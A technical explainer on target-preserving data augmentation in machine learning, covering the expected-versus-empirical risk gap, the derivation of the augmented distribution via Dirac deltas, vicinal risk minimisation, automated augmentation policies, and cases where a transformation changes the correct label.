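# Target-preserving data augmentation: how random label-keeping transformations narrow the gap between expected and empirical risk

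## Expected risk, empirical risk and the gap between them

Target-preserving data augmentation trains a machine-learning model on randomly altered copies of its training data, each with the original's label. For example, a photograph labelled "cat" may appear flipped left to right at one point in training and cropped slightly off centre or slightly darkened at others, always with the label "cat".

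Practitioners use target-preserving augmentation because labelled data are finite. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers, 2017) describes it as an attempt to bridge the "limited-data gap" between the expected risk and the empirical risk. The random transformations turn the training set into a larger distribution, Q, and practitioners hope that training on Q brings the two risks closer together.

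### Two averages of one loss

An example is a pair $(x, t)$. The input $x$ might be the pixel values of an image. The target $t$, also called the label, is the desired output for that input, such as the class "cat" or, for a language model, the next word piece in a text. A model is a function $f$ that turns an input into a prediction $f(x)$. A loss $\ell(f(x), t)$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the target. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average over many examples is the error rate.

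Theory represents the source of the examples by a probability distribution P over pairs $(x, t)$, which nobody knows. The standard assumption is that the training examples and all later examples are independent draws from this same P. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, calls the assumption "certainly not true in reality" and adopts it anyway as a reasonable starting point. The expected risk of a model is its average loss over P:

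$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),t)\big]$$

The training set is a finite sample from P, $(x_1,t_1),\dots,(x_n,t_n)$, and the empirical risk is the average loss over that sample:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),t_i)$$

Anyone who will use a model cares about its expected risk, which nobody can compute, but its empirical risk is easy to compute. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, calls the obvious substitution empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the available function with the lowest empirical risk and relying on its expected risk being close to the lowest possible. The risk gap is the difference $R(f) - \hat{R}(f)$ for the same model. Many authors take its absolute value, but the sign is worth keeping because the gap is harmful when it is positive, meaning the model does worse on new examples than its training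 score suggests. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) uses "overfitting" to mean a large gap.

### When empirical risk is a good estimate, and when it is not

Suppose someone hands over a finished classifier whose expected risk is 0.1, and we run it on 1,000 fresh examples. Each example is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" one time in ten. The share of wrong answers is right on average, and its standard error is

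$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

so about 95 times in 100 the measured error rate will lie between 0.081 and 0.119. Four times as many examples would halve the standard error. Cho also derives a guarantee that needs no knowledge of the true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, for any loss between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(|R(f)-\hat{R}(f)| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

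With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this gives $\epsilon \approx 0.043$. This bound is much cruder than the coin-toss calculation, but it holds for any $P$.

All of this requires choosing the model before drawing the examples. Cho calls this "a catch", since learning means picking a model by its score on the data. Picking alone is enough to create a gap, even among worthless models. Suppose a million classifiers for a ten-class problem each output labels at random, so each has an expected risk of 0.9. If we score them all on the same 1,000 examples and keep the best, its empirical risk will be around 0.85, even though it is no better than the others and guessed more of those labels correctly only by chance.

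If the choice is among $K$ models, the inequality has to cover the unluckiest of them, and at confidence $1-\delta$ the margin becomes

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a million models and 1,000 examples, the margin is about 0.094 instead of 0.043, and bringing it back down to 0.043 takes roughly 4,700 examples. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models, not exponentially as Cho's commentary says. A learner can therefore choose fairly safely from a great many models, as long as the logarithm of their number is small relative to $n$. Deep networks are far outside that range, as shown below.

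*Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) explains why the loss on training examples is an unreliable estimate of expected risk. The law of large numbers applies when the model is fixed before the examples are drawn. In training, the model depends on the examples, so their losses are no longer independent draws from one fixed distribution. The usual remedy is to score the finished model once on a held-out set of examples that played no part in training. Practitioners often neglect Schmidt's warning that adjusting the training settings until the held-out score improves effectively turns the held-out set into training data, which makes its score unreliable for the same reason.

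A lookup table is an extreme example of the gap between empirical and expected risk. Suppose a model stores 1,000 labelled training images from ten equally common classes, returns the stored label for any image in the table, and returns "ship" for anything else. It makes no mistakes on the training set, so its empirical risk is 0. A new photograph practically never matches a stored one pixel for pixel, so the model labels new images "ship" and is wrong nine times in ten. Its expected risk, and therefore the risk gap, is about 0.9. If this model had been fixed in advance, its probability of classifying 1,000 fresh examples perfectly would have been $10^{-1000}$; it classifies the training set perfectly because it was built from those examples.

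### How training adjusts a deep network

A deep network could in principle end up as such a table or as something much better, and the training procedure is the same in both cases. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers, and each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the products and one more adjustable constant (a bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve called an activation function. Alasmary (2026), in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, works through a toy network with 3 inputs, two intermediate layers of 5 and 4 units, and 3 outputs, which has 47 weights and 12 biases. The outputs of the intermediate layers are called hidden features. In an image classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and a final formula converts the scores into probabilities.

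Training needs a loss that responds to small changes in the weights, but a tiny change to one weight almost always leaves the zero-one loss the same because every answer stays the same. The usual replacement is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct target. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99.

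Since the weights sit inside nested curves, no formula gives the best values directly, and training proceeds by small corrections. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes; the backpropagation algorithm computes it by working backwards from the output layer. A gradient step moves every weight a little way against its rate:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\, g$$

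where $g$ is the gradient and the small number $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Computing $g$ over the whole training set for each step would be too slow, so each step uses a minibatch, a small random subset of the examples, whose gradient is a noisy but on average correct estimate of the full one. One pass through the training set is an epoch. With 50,000 images and minibatches of 100, an epoch is 500 steps, and training commonly runs for dozens of epochs or more. Without augmentation, then, the same images drive the weights again and again. P enters nowhere except through those images. Each step lowers, on average, the empirical risk (measured now in cross-entropy), and any improvement in the expected risk comes along as a by-product.

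### Why a large network can fit everything

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how far this process can go. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and replaced every training label with a random one, which left no relation between image and label to learn. They then trained a small version of Inception, an image classifier, with 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 per training image. It reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, which is chance level. A standard network trained with ordinary gradient steps had memorized its training set like a lookup table.

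Zhang and colleagues fitted the random labels without changing the training settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Networks also fitted the training data when the researchers replaced the images with pure noise. On the much larger ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception model fitted 95.20% of a set of random labels.

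In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues explain this capacity with a short construction, which proves that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction uses $d$ weights to map each input to a different single number, and sorts the inputs by that number. The network has $n$ units, each of which outputs zero up to its own threshold and rises steadily beyond it, with one threshold just below each input's number. The first input activates only the first unit, so that unit's output weight can be set to give the first label exactly. The second input activates the first two units, and because the first unit's weight is already fixed, the second unit's weight is set to make up the difference. Each later input likewise activates one new unit, whose output weight can be set to fit that input's label. For the CIFAR-10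 images, which the researchers cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the construction needs about 102,000 weights. The small Inception had sixteen times as many.

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. That gradient steps find such weights is an experimental result, and the random-label runs supply it.

The margin for a choice among $K$ models is useless for a network this large. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the small Inception has about $2^{53{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and with 50,000 examples the formula allows a risk gap of up to 19, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Yet when Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on the true labels, without augmentation, it again reached 100% accuracy on the training set and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. The empirical risk was 0 in both runs, but the expected risk was roughly 0.90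 in the earlier run and 0.14 in this one, so neither the network's size nor its training score can explain the difference.

Those last two figures are estimates. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) stresses that the risk gap is defined in terms of P, and that test error minus training error only estimates it, subject to noise in the test set, repeated use of that set and any drift between the test data and P. With 10,000 test images the noise is small, with a standard error of about 0.0035 for an error rate of 0.14.

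### A small gap is not a low risk

A predictor that outputs "ship" for every image is useless, but its risk gap is practically zero because its empirical risk on a balanced training set and its expected risk are both 0.9. Judged by the gap alone, it would rank above every network in the table below.

| Predictor, ten balanced classes | Empirical risk | Expected risk | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|
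| "Ship" every time | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Lookup table of 1,000 images | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Small Inception, random labels | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Plain network with three layers of 512 units, true labels | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Small Inception, true labels | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The lower three rows come from the test scores of Zhang and colleagues.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, draw the same distinction in general terms. A model that is too simple to capture the pattern underfits, so both risks are high even though the gap between them may be tiny. Statisticians long took a perfect fit to the training data as a warning of overfitting. Deep networks have weakened that rule because they often fit their training data completely and still do well on new data, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. In several kinds of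 model, test error falls as the model grows, rises as it becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again as it grows further.

A model that fits its training data perfectly cannot always reach a gap of zero. Suppose 5% of labels cannot be predicted from the image, because the picture is ambiguous or the person labelling it made a mistake. Then every classifier has an expected risk of at least 0.05, so a classifier with an empirical risk of 0 has a gap of at least 0.05, however many examples it trained on.

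Expected risk is empirical risk plus the gap between the two, and a method that changes one term usually changes the other. If augmentation narrows the gap by 0.05 but raises the empirical risk by 0.06, the expected risk rises by 0.01, so the model is worse.

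## How random transformations turn a training set into a distribution

Kukačka and colleagues derive an explicit formula for Q, which settles what training with augmentation actually minimises.

### From altered copies to Q

A random transformation $\tau_\theta$ is a function whose parameters $\theta$ are drawn anew from a distribution $p(\theta)$ each time it is applied. For a left-right flip, $\theta$ is a coin toss that determines whether to mirror the image. For a rotation, $\theta$ is an angle, perhaps drawn uniformly from −10 to 10 degrees. For Gaussian noise, $\theta$ is a list of small random numbers, one per pixel, and $\tau_\theta(x) = x + \theta$. If $p(\theta)$ puts all its probability on a single value, each image has only one transformed version and the training set stays the same size.

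Target-preserving augmentation trains on $(\tau_\theta(x_i), t_i)$ instead of $(x_i, t_i)$. The loss on example $i$ now depends on the draw, so we average it over all possible draws, and then over the examples. The result is the augmented risk:

$$\hat{R}_Q(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell\big(f(\tau_\theta(x_i)),t_i\big)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

For the coin-toss flip, the integral is the average of two losses. If a network has a loss of 0.1 on a photograph and 0.7 on its mirror image, that photograph contributes 0.4.

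Written this way, the augmented risk still looks like an average over $n$ training examples. To turn it into an average over one distribution, Kukačka and colleagues use the Dirac delta function. $\delta(x-a)$ stands for one unit of probability packed into the single point $a$: it is zero everywhere else, and its integral is 1. Averaging any function against this spike returns the function's value at $a$:

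$$\int g(x)\,\delta(x-a)\,dx = g(a)$$

The derivation uses this rule backwards. It rewrites the loss on one view as an integral over all possible inputs and targets, with one spike at the view and another at the label:

$$\ell\big(f(\tau_\theta(x_i)),t_i\big) = \iint \ell\big(f(x),t\big)\,\delta\big(x-\tau_\theta(x_i)\big)\,\delta(t-t_i)\,dt\,dx$$

Substituting this into the augmented risk and changing the order of the sum and the integrals gives

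$$\hat{R}_Q(f) = \iint \ell\big(f(x),t\big)\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \delta\big(x-\tau_\theta(x_i)\big)\,\delta(t-t_i)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta\right]dt\,dx$$

Neither $i$ nor $\theta$ appears in the loss any more. Everything about the training set and the transformations now sits inside the bracket, which we can call $q(x,t)$. It is never negative. It also integrates to 1, because each spike does, $p(\theta)$ does, and the average of $n$ ones is 1. So $q$ is a probability density, the density of Q, and

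$$\hat{R}_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),t)\big]$$

Sampling from $q$ means picking each training example with probability $1/n$, drawing $\theta$, transforming the input and keeping the label. If flips are the only transformation, Q puts probability $1/(2n)$ on each photograph and each mirror image. With no transformation, Q puts probability $1/n$ on each training example, and the augmented risk equals the empirical risk. The augmented risk has the same form as the expected risk, with Q in place of P, so the two would be equal if Q were P.

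### Vicinal risk minimisation

The idea of spreading out the spikes is older than its use in deep learning. Vapnik introduced it briefly in a 1999 book, and Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, developed it. They observed that minimising the empirical risk amounts to pretending that P consists of spikes at the training examples, and that a spike is a very naive guess at how probability lies around an example. They replaced the spike at each input $x_i$ with a density $P_{x_i}$ covering its vicinity, meaning its neighbourhood, and kept the spike at the label:

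$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell\big(f(x),t_i\big)\,dP_{x_i}(x)$$

The augmented risk is this formula with $P_{x_i}$ taken to be the distribution of $\tau_\theta(x_i)$.

According to *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018), Vapnik had suggested two vicinities: a uniform distribution over a ball around the example, and a Gaussian. A Gaussian vicinity of width $\sigma$ corresponds to adding Gaussian noise to the input. At $\sigma = 0$ it shrinks to a spike, and the vicinal risk equals the empirical risk. When a straight line can separate two classes, every separating line has an empirical risk of 0, so the empirical risk can't be used to choose between them. But as $\sigma$ shrinks towards 0, the line with the lowest vicinal risk approaches the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, a result that Chapelle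 and colleagues credit to Tong and Koller.

Chapelle and colleagues tested Gaussian vicinities on small training sets with linear classifiers. When the task was to separate handwritten ones from other digits, with 250 training examples of each, the maximum-margin classifier had an error rate of 3.34%. Minimising the vicinal risk reduced this to 2.79% with the same Gaussian width for every example, and to 2.54% when they set each example's width from its distances to the other training images.

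A Gaussian spreads probability equally in every direction, which suits few real variations of an image. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many pixel values in a coordinated way, while random noise of the same overall size makes the photograph grainy without moving it. Chapelle and colleagues therefore also describe vicinities that stretch along the directions of harmless change, such as shifts and rotations of the characters in a text-recognition dataset. Random flips, crops and rotations produce vicinities of this kind. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) still uses this framing, and starts from the observation that the spikes leave zero probability between training examples.

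### One training step

Practitioners don't compute the augmented risk in full. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) describes the procedure they use instead. After drawing a minibatch, they draw a fresh $\theta$ for each example, transform the input and keep the label, then take an ordinary gradient step on the transformed examples.

Each example appears in only one view per step, so the network does no more gradient computation than it would without augmentation. The single view is enough because its gradient is right on average. Write $f_w$ for the network with weights $w$. With $i$ drawn uniformly from the training set and $\theta$ from $p(\theta)$,

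$$\mathbb{E}_{i,\theta}\Big[\nabla_w \ell\big(f_w(\tau_\theta(x_i)),t_i\big)\Big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \nabla_w \ell\big(f_w(\tau_\theta(x_i)),t_i\big)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = \nabla_w \hat{R}_Q(f_w)$$

The first equality writes out the average. The second holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, provided the loss is smooth enough to differentiate under the integral. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to some weight is 0.2 on a photograph and 0.6 on its mirror image. The derivative of the augmented risk is then 0.4. Each step uses either 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, so the steps are noisy but correct on average.

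The equation assumes that examples are drawn independently, but training loops usually shuffle the training set and go through it once per epoch. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, points out that $n$ independent draws would reach only about 63% of the images. Switching from independent draws to shuffled epochs raised the accuracy of Jordan's network from 93.40% to 93.92%. Within an epoch, each minibatch can contain only images not yet used, so the gradient is not exactly unbiased at every step, but $\theta$ is still drawn anew each time.

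### How many views there are

The usual CIFAR-10 augmentation pads each 32×32 image with 4 pixels on every side, cuts a random 32×32 window from the padded image, and mirrors the result half the time. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNet image classifiers, adopted it from earlier work. The padded image is 40×40, so the window can start at any of 9 horizontal and 9 vertical positions. That makes 81 crops, or 162 views with flips, a figure that *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) also gives. For 50,000 training images, Q is a uniform distribution over 8.1 million labelled views.

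Training does not get through all of them. In 200 epochs, a common length for CIFAR-10, an image comes up 200 times, each time in a random view, and the expected number of different views is

$$162\left(1-\left(\tfrac{161}{162}\right)^{200}\right) \approx 115$$

The other 47 versions never come up, and for about 29% of the images, the missing versions include the original photograph, centred and unflipped. Roughly 14,500 of the 50,000 images therefore contribute to training only through altered copies, although the ResNet experiments tested the network on unaltered images.

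The 8.1 million views are less useful than 8.1 million separate photographs, because the 162 views of a cat photograph all show the same cat. Even the most extreme crop keeps 28×28 of the original 32×32 pixels, or 77% of the picture.

Because training samples Q incompletely, the order of sampling has some effect. With random flips, on average half the images keep the same orientation in two consecutive epochs, so the two epochs cover only $1.5n$ of the $2n$ possible inputs. Jordan flips a random half of the images in the first epoch and then alternates, which covers all $2n$ in any two consecutive epochs. In the long run each orientation comes up half the time under either scheme, so both approximate the same Q. Alternating gave better accuracy in all 24 CIFAR-10 settings Jordan tried, with 400 training runs per scheme in each setting. The gains were small, with error falling from 6.26% to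 6.13% in one 20-epoch setting.

*Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) compares drawing new transformations at every training step with drawing one random set beforehand and reusing it throughout. Both approaches target the risk averaged over all possible transformations. Under smoothness assumptions, bringing the gradient of that risk down to size $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ draws with fresh sampling and $\log|G|/\epsilon^2$ with a fixed set, where $|G|$ is the number of possible transformations. The fixed set reduces the number of draws but not the computation. It needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, and each step computes gradients for the whole set, so by the same bounds the computation per example is about $\log|G|/\epsilon^4$, no less than with fresh sampling. The result is useful where finding a valid transformation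 takes a lot of work. A random crop takes almost no computation, so fresh draws remain the sensible default for images.

### Sorting the methods

Flips and crops are two of many augmentation methods. Kukačka and colleagues classify the methods of their time by how $\theta$ is chosen, what the choice depends on and where the transformation acts. The table gives examples.

| Method | Choice of $\theta$ | $\theta$ depends on | Acts on | Domain | Phase |
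|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts, rotations, elastic distortions | Random | Nothing | Input | Images | Training |
| Gaussian noise | Random | Nothing | Input | Any | Training |
| Distortions learned for each class | Random | Class and training set | Input | Images | Training |
| Adversarial examples | Optimised | Input and a chosen false target | Input | Any | Training |
| Noise on hidden units | Random | Nothing | Hidden features | Any | Training |
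| Averaging predictions over several views | Random | Nothing | Input | Images | Test |
| Label smoothing | Fixed | Nothing | Target | Any | Training |

If $\theta$ depends on the input or the class, the derivation of Q still holds with $p(\theta\,|\,x_i,t_i)$ in place of $p(\theta)$. A class-dependent distribution could allow wide rotations for photographs of flowers but only narrow ones for handwritten digits, because half a turn makes a 6 into a 9.

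Adversarial augmentation uses an optimisation procedure to search for the $\theta$ that most increases the network's error, usually within a limit on how far the input may move. A version that needs less computation draws several values at random and keeps the one that gives the highest error. Since the worst $\theta$ depends on the current weights, Q shifts as the network learns, and training no longer minimises an average over one fixed distribution.

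Kukačka and colleagues find domain-specific transformations such as rotation only at the input, because these rely on knowledge about images and it is unclear what rotating a hidden feature would mean. Hidden features get general-purpose random transformations instead, such as noise or dropout, which sets randomly chosen features to zero.

Transforming images at test time does not change Q. This technique runs the trained network on several views of each new image and averages the outputs. Jordan's fastest method reaches 94.0% accuracy with six views per test image and 93.2% without this technique.

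Label smoothing changes the target, so it is not target-preserving augmentation. It moves a fixed share of the target's probability from the correct class to all classes equally. At the rate of 0.2 that Jordan uses with ten classes, "cat" becomes 0.82 for cat and 0.02 for each of the other nine. The image stays the same and the number of examples does not grow. Mixup changes both the image and the target. Chen and colleagues describe it as training on weighted averages of two images and of their labels, so an even blend of a cat and a dog has the target "half cat, half dog". The spike $\delta(t-t_i)$ in the derivation of Q rules out both methods. Mixup still fits the wider vicinal idea, which allows any estimate of P, including one that spreads out the labels.

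### Choosing p(θ)

For most of the field's history, people chose the transformations and their strengths by hand, and these choices did not transfer well between datasets. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) note in *AutoAugment* that horizontal flips help on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

Learning $p(\theta)$ together with the network's weights by lowering the training loss alone makes the distribution collapse onto the transformation that does nothing, because unaltered images are usually the easiest to fit. In *Learning Augmentation Distributions using Transformed Risk Minimization*, Chatzipantazis, Pertigkiozolou and colleagues (2023) explain this problem and address it by adding a term to the loss that rewards frequent and wide transformations. Their method learns the probability and range of each transformation together with the weights. On a set of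 randomly rotated digits, it correctly learned to rotate.

AutoAugment avoids the collapse by scoring each candidate policy on held-out images. A policy has five sub-policies, each of which applies two image operations in sequence. Each operation can be one of 16 types, with 10 possible strengths and 11 possible probabilities, so there are about $2.9 \times 10^{32}$ policies. A controller network proposes a policy, a small classifier trains with it on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier's held-out accuracy becomes the controller's reward. The CIFAR-10 search tried about 15,000 policies and took 5,000 GPU hours. A large network trained with the resulting policy had a test error of 1.5%, compared with the previous best of 2.1%.

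Searching with a small network on a small dataset introduces a bias. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) found in *RandAugment* that the best strength grows with both the size of the network and the size of the training set. The second effect is surprising, because small datasets would seem to need the most augmentation. They guess that strong distortion obscures the signal when examples are few. RandAugment drops the separate search and applies $N$ operations, each picked with equal probability from 14, all at one strength $M$. A few trial runs on the real task are enough to set $N$ and $M$. Its accuracy matched AutoAugment's almost everywhere.

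*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) also removes the two numbers. For each image, it randomly picks one operation and one of 31 strength levels. Q is then a plain average of the distributions that each operation would produce alone. The table compares the methods, using the same network design, on CIFAR-100, which has images like CIFAR-10's but in 100 classes. All of the methods are applied on top of the hand-made crops and flips, and search compute is given as a multiple of the compute used to train the final network.

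| Method | What sets $p(\theta)$ | Search cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe alone | People | None | 82.2% |
| AutoAugment | Learned controller | 40 to 800 | 82.9% |
| RandAugment | Trial runs over two numbers | 4 to 80 | 83.3% |
| TrivialAugment | Uniform chance | None | 84.3% |

Part of TrivialAugment's lead comes from its wider strength ranges, such as rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of 30. With RandAugment's ranges it scored 83.5%. Müller and Hutter also compared it with a method that rewards policies for lowering training accuracy, and the two scored 84.6% and 84.5% on CIFAR-100 in a setup that used more compute. Random choice did about as well as an elaborate search, which suggests that, for image classification, most of the benefit comes from using a varied mixture of transformations and the exact proportions matter little. However, Müller and Hutter found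 that TrivialAugment needs tuning for object detection, where a system must also locate things in the picture.

*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) still describes 4-pixel padding, a random crop and a flip as the standard transformations for CIFAR. Newer proposals mostly try to fit $p(\theta)$ to the image or to the stage of training. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) does this without a search, and notes that methods that adjust the policy during training often have to augment each batch repeatedly or run an extra network. *Ctrl-A* (2026) adapts the augmentation while the network trains. According to *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026), automated searches have all chosen from a fixed set of operations, though studies of individual operations keep finding gains on particular tasks that no such set accounts for. It proposes having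 a large language model design the transformations.

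## What it takes for a transformation to preserve the target

The formula for Q attaches the original label to every view, whatever the transformation has done to the input. Whether the label still fits is a separate question. Many authors settle it by calling a transformation "label-preserving", but that phrase has at least four meanings:

- The training procedure copies the label. Target-preserving augmentation does this by definition.
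- The true label probabilities stay the same, $p(t\mid\tau(x)) = p(t\mid x)$. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) uses "label invariant" in this sense.
- The altered inputs have the same distribution as the originals, so nobody could tell from a pile of images whether someone had transformed them.
- The trained model is invariant, $f(\tau(x)) = f(x)$.

The table applies the first three meanings to six cases. Segmentation means labelling every pixel of a picture, and a mask is the resulting map of labels.

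| Case | Procedure copies the label | True label unchanged | Altered inputs as common as originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph, mirrored | Yes | Yes | Very nearly |
| The same, with a smoothed label | No | Yes | Very nearly |
| Printed 6, turned upside down | Yes | No | No |
| Chest X-ray, mirrored, target "pneumonia" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Segmentation, photograph mirrored, old mask | Yes | No | Very nearly |
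| Segmentation, photograph and mask both mirrored | No | No | Very nearly |

None of these three properties guarantees another, because for any two columns, taken in either order, some row has a yes in the first and a no in the second.

Let the transformed population $P_\tau$ be the distribution we get by transforming draws from $P$. The label on a view $x'$ follows $p(t\mid x)$, where $x$ is the original input. If the transformation preserves the distribution of inputs and $p(t\mid x) = p(t\mid x')$, then $P_\tau = P$. Otherwise $P_\tau$ generally differs from $P$, which biases the augmented risk.

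A trained network may not be invariant to a transformation that preserves the target. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) trained a network on upright MNIST digits. It classified 98.8% of upright test digits correctly but only 40.7% after random quarter turns, although most digits keep their identity when turned. Conversely, a predictor that outputs "ship" for every image is invariant to every transformation, including those that change the target.

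### A 6 turned upside down

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, classify the effects of a transformation by what it turns an input into. A half turn changes a 0 into another possible 0, so the symmetry is correct. It changes a 6 into a 9, which makes it incorrect, and a 4 into a shape that matches no digit, which makes it extrinsic. Such a shape has zero probability under P, so $p(t\mid\tau(x))$ cannot be learned from data, and we have to rely on the label a person would give the picture.

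Incorrect symmetry sets a minimum error for an invariant model. Such a model gives the same answer for every view in an orbit, the set of views that the transformations can make from one example. At best, it predicts the most common true label in the orbit and gets the rest wrong. If rotated 6s look exactly like 9s and the two digits are equally common, the model gets at least half of them wrong. Since 6 and 9 make up a fifth of all digits, its error is at least 10%.

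Wang and colleagues tested this with a network built to give the same output when an image is mirrored or rotated by quarter turns. On printed digits, its accuracy on 6s was 63.08%, against 94.93% for an ordinary network. Its overall accuracy was 92.5%, slightly above the predicted ceiling of 90%, probably because a rotated 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. Handwritten 6s and 9s are easier to tell apart, and accuracy on handwritten 6s fell only from 97.99% to 93.71%. The largest loss among handwritten digits was on 2s, from 98.62% to 91.84%, because a 2 flipped top to bottom resembles a 5.

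A network trained with augmentation need not be invariant, so these lower bounds don't strictly apply to it, but it does receive the labels "6" and "9" for nearly the same picture. Lawrence and colleagues instead treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that happen to look alike, so a half turn produces unusual inputs but leaves the labels correct. Both readings are defensible. If a careful reader can still recognise the turned digit as a 6, the kept label is right, and the image is just one that will never come up in use. In a font where the two shapes coincide, the label is wrong.

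### Correct labels on inputs that never occur

Whether a transformation preserves the target depends on the task as much as on the image. The heart normally lies left of centre, so a mirrored chest X-ray shows an anatomy that few patients have, but the label "pneumonia" remains correct. If the target is "fluid around the left lung", the same flip makes the original label false.

Augmentation can lower accuracy on small datasets, which are common in medicine. In *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026), researchers made 2,400 altered copies of 600 chest X-rays, half of them positive for COVID-19, and test accuracy fell by an average of 24.75% across all their networks. They suspect the loss came from making too many copies of too few originals. The result doesn't show whether mirroring in particular lowers accuracy.

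To test whether transformed inputs stand out, Lawrence and colleagues transform a random half of a dataset and train a small network to tell the two halves apart. An accuracy of 50% means the network can't distinguish them. With random quarter turns, the best possible score is 87.5%, because one in four of the transformed images is turned by zero degrees. On MNIST the network scored 86.9%, so the orientation of the digits is almost completely fixed.

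Unusual training inputs can do harm even when every label is right. On ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional models of objects in 40 categories, random rotations in training lowered accuracy on unrotated test objects from 78.14% to 61.97%, although rotating an object does not change its category. But on QM7b, a set of small molecules, rotation reduced the error in predicting polarisability, a property that does not depend on a molecule's orientation, from 0.72 to 0.55 atomic units. It did so even though the test network could spot rotated molecules 89.7% of the time.

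The difference may be how much the original pose helps to predict the target, since random rotation removes that information. Lawrence and colleagues predicted ModelNet40 categories from pose alone with 12.5% accuracy, against 8.9% when they randomised the pose. For the original molecular targets they checked, pose improved the predictions by only 2 to 5%.

They also prove a version of this for linear regression. Suppose the transformation doesn't affect the true function's output, but a feature that it changes is strongly correlated with one that it leaves alone. The changing feature is then a second source of the same information, and augmentation scrambles it. Augmentation gives a higher error when there are more features than examples and few correlated directions compared with the number of examples. When there are well under as many features as examples, and no other penalty on the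 weights, augmentation always helps in this linear model.

### Crops, colours and masks

The usual ImageNet augmentation, the random resized crop, cuts out a window covering a random share of the picture, commonly drawn uniformly between 8% and 100%, and rescales it to a fixed size. About 46% of such crops keep less than half of the picture, whereas the CIFAR-10 crops always keep at least 77%. A photograph labelled "academic gown" can turn into a close-up of the mortarboard hat above the gown and keep its label. This can happen because the label was correct for the whole picture, and the dataset doesn't record which part made it correct.

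Colour changes raise the same difficulty for a different set of classes. A shift of hue leaves a car a car, but it can make a ripe tomato look unripe, which matters if the classes are "ripe" and "unripe". The altered picture may be a perfectly ordinary photograph of a green tomato, so a test for unusual inputs would miss the error. (Swapping one word in a text can likewise reverse its meaning and leave a normal sentence.)

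In segmentation, a transformation that moves the image's contents must move the target too. If a row of four pixels has the mask "cat, cat, grass, grass", mirroring the row puts the grass first and makes the original mask wrong at every pixel, so we have to mirror the mask as well. We then want the network to be equivariant, $f(\tau(x)) = \tau(f(x))$, meaning that its output changes in the same way as its input. Darkening the image moves nothing, so the original mask stays correct and the augmentation is target-preserving.

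Requiring equivariance can also be a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that either stacks one block on another or sorts blocks, with the red cube going left and the yellow triangle right. Mirroring both the scene and the action gives a correct example for stacking, but in sorting it sends the blocks to the wrong sides. If a fraction $c$ of the tasks are stacking, a mirror-equivariant controller can succeed at most $0.5 + 0.5c$ of the time, and the measured success rates were close to this bound.

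### A wrongly kept label is label noise

A crop that removes the labeled object adds a wrong label to the training data, as an annotation mistake would. Unlike annotation mistakes, which may occur anywhere in the data, these errors depend on the class and on the strength of the transformation.

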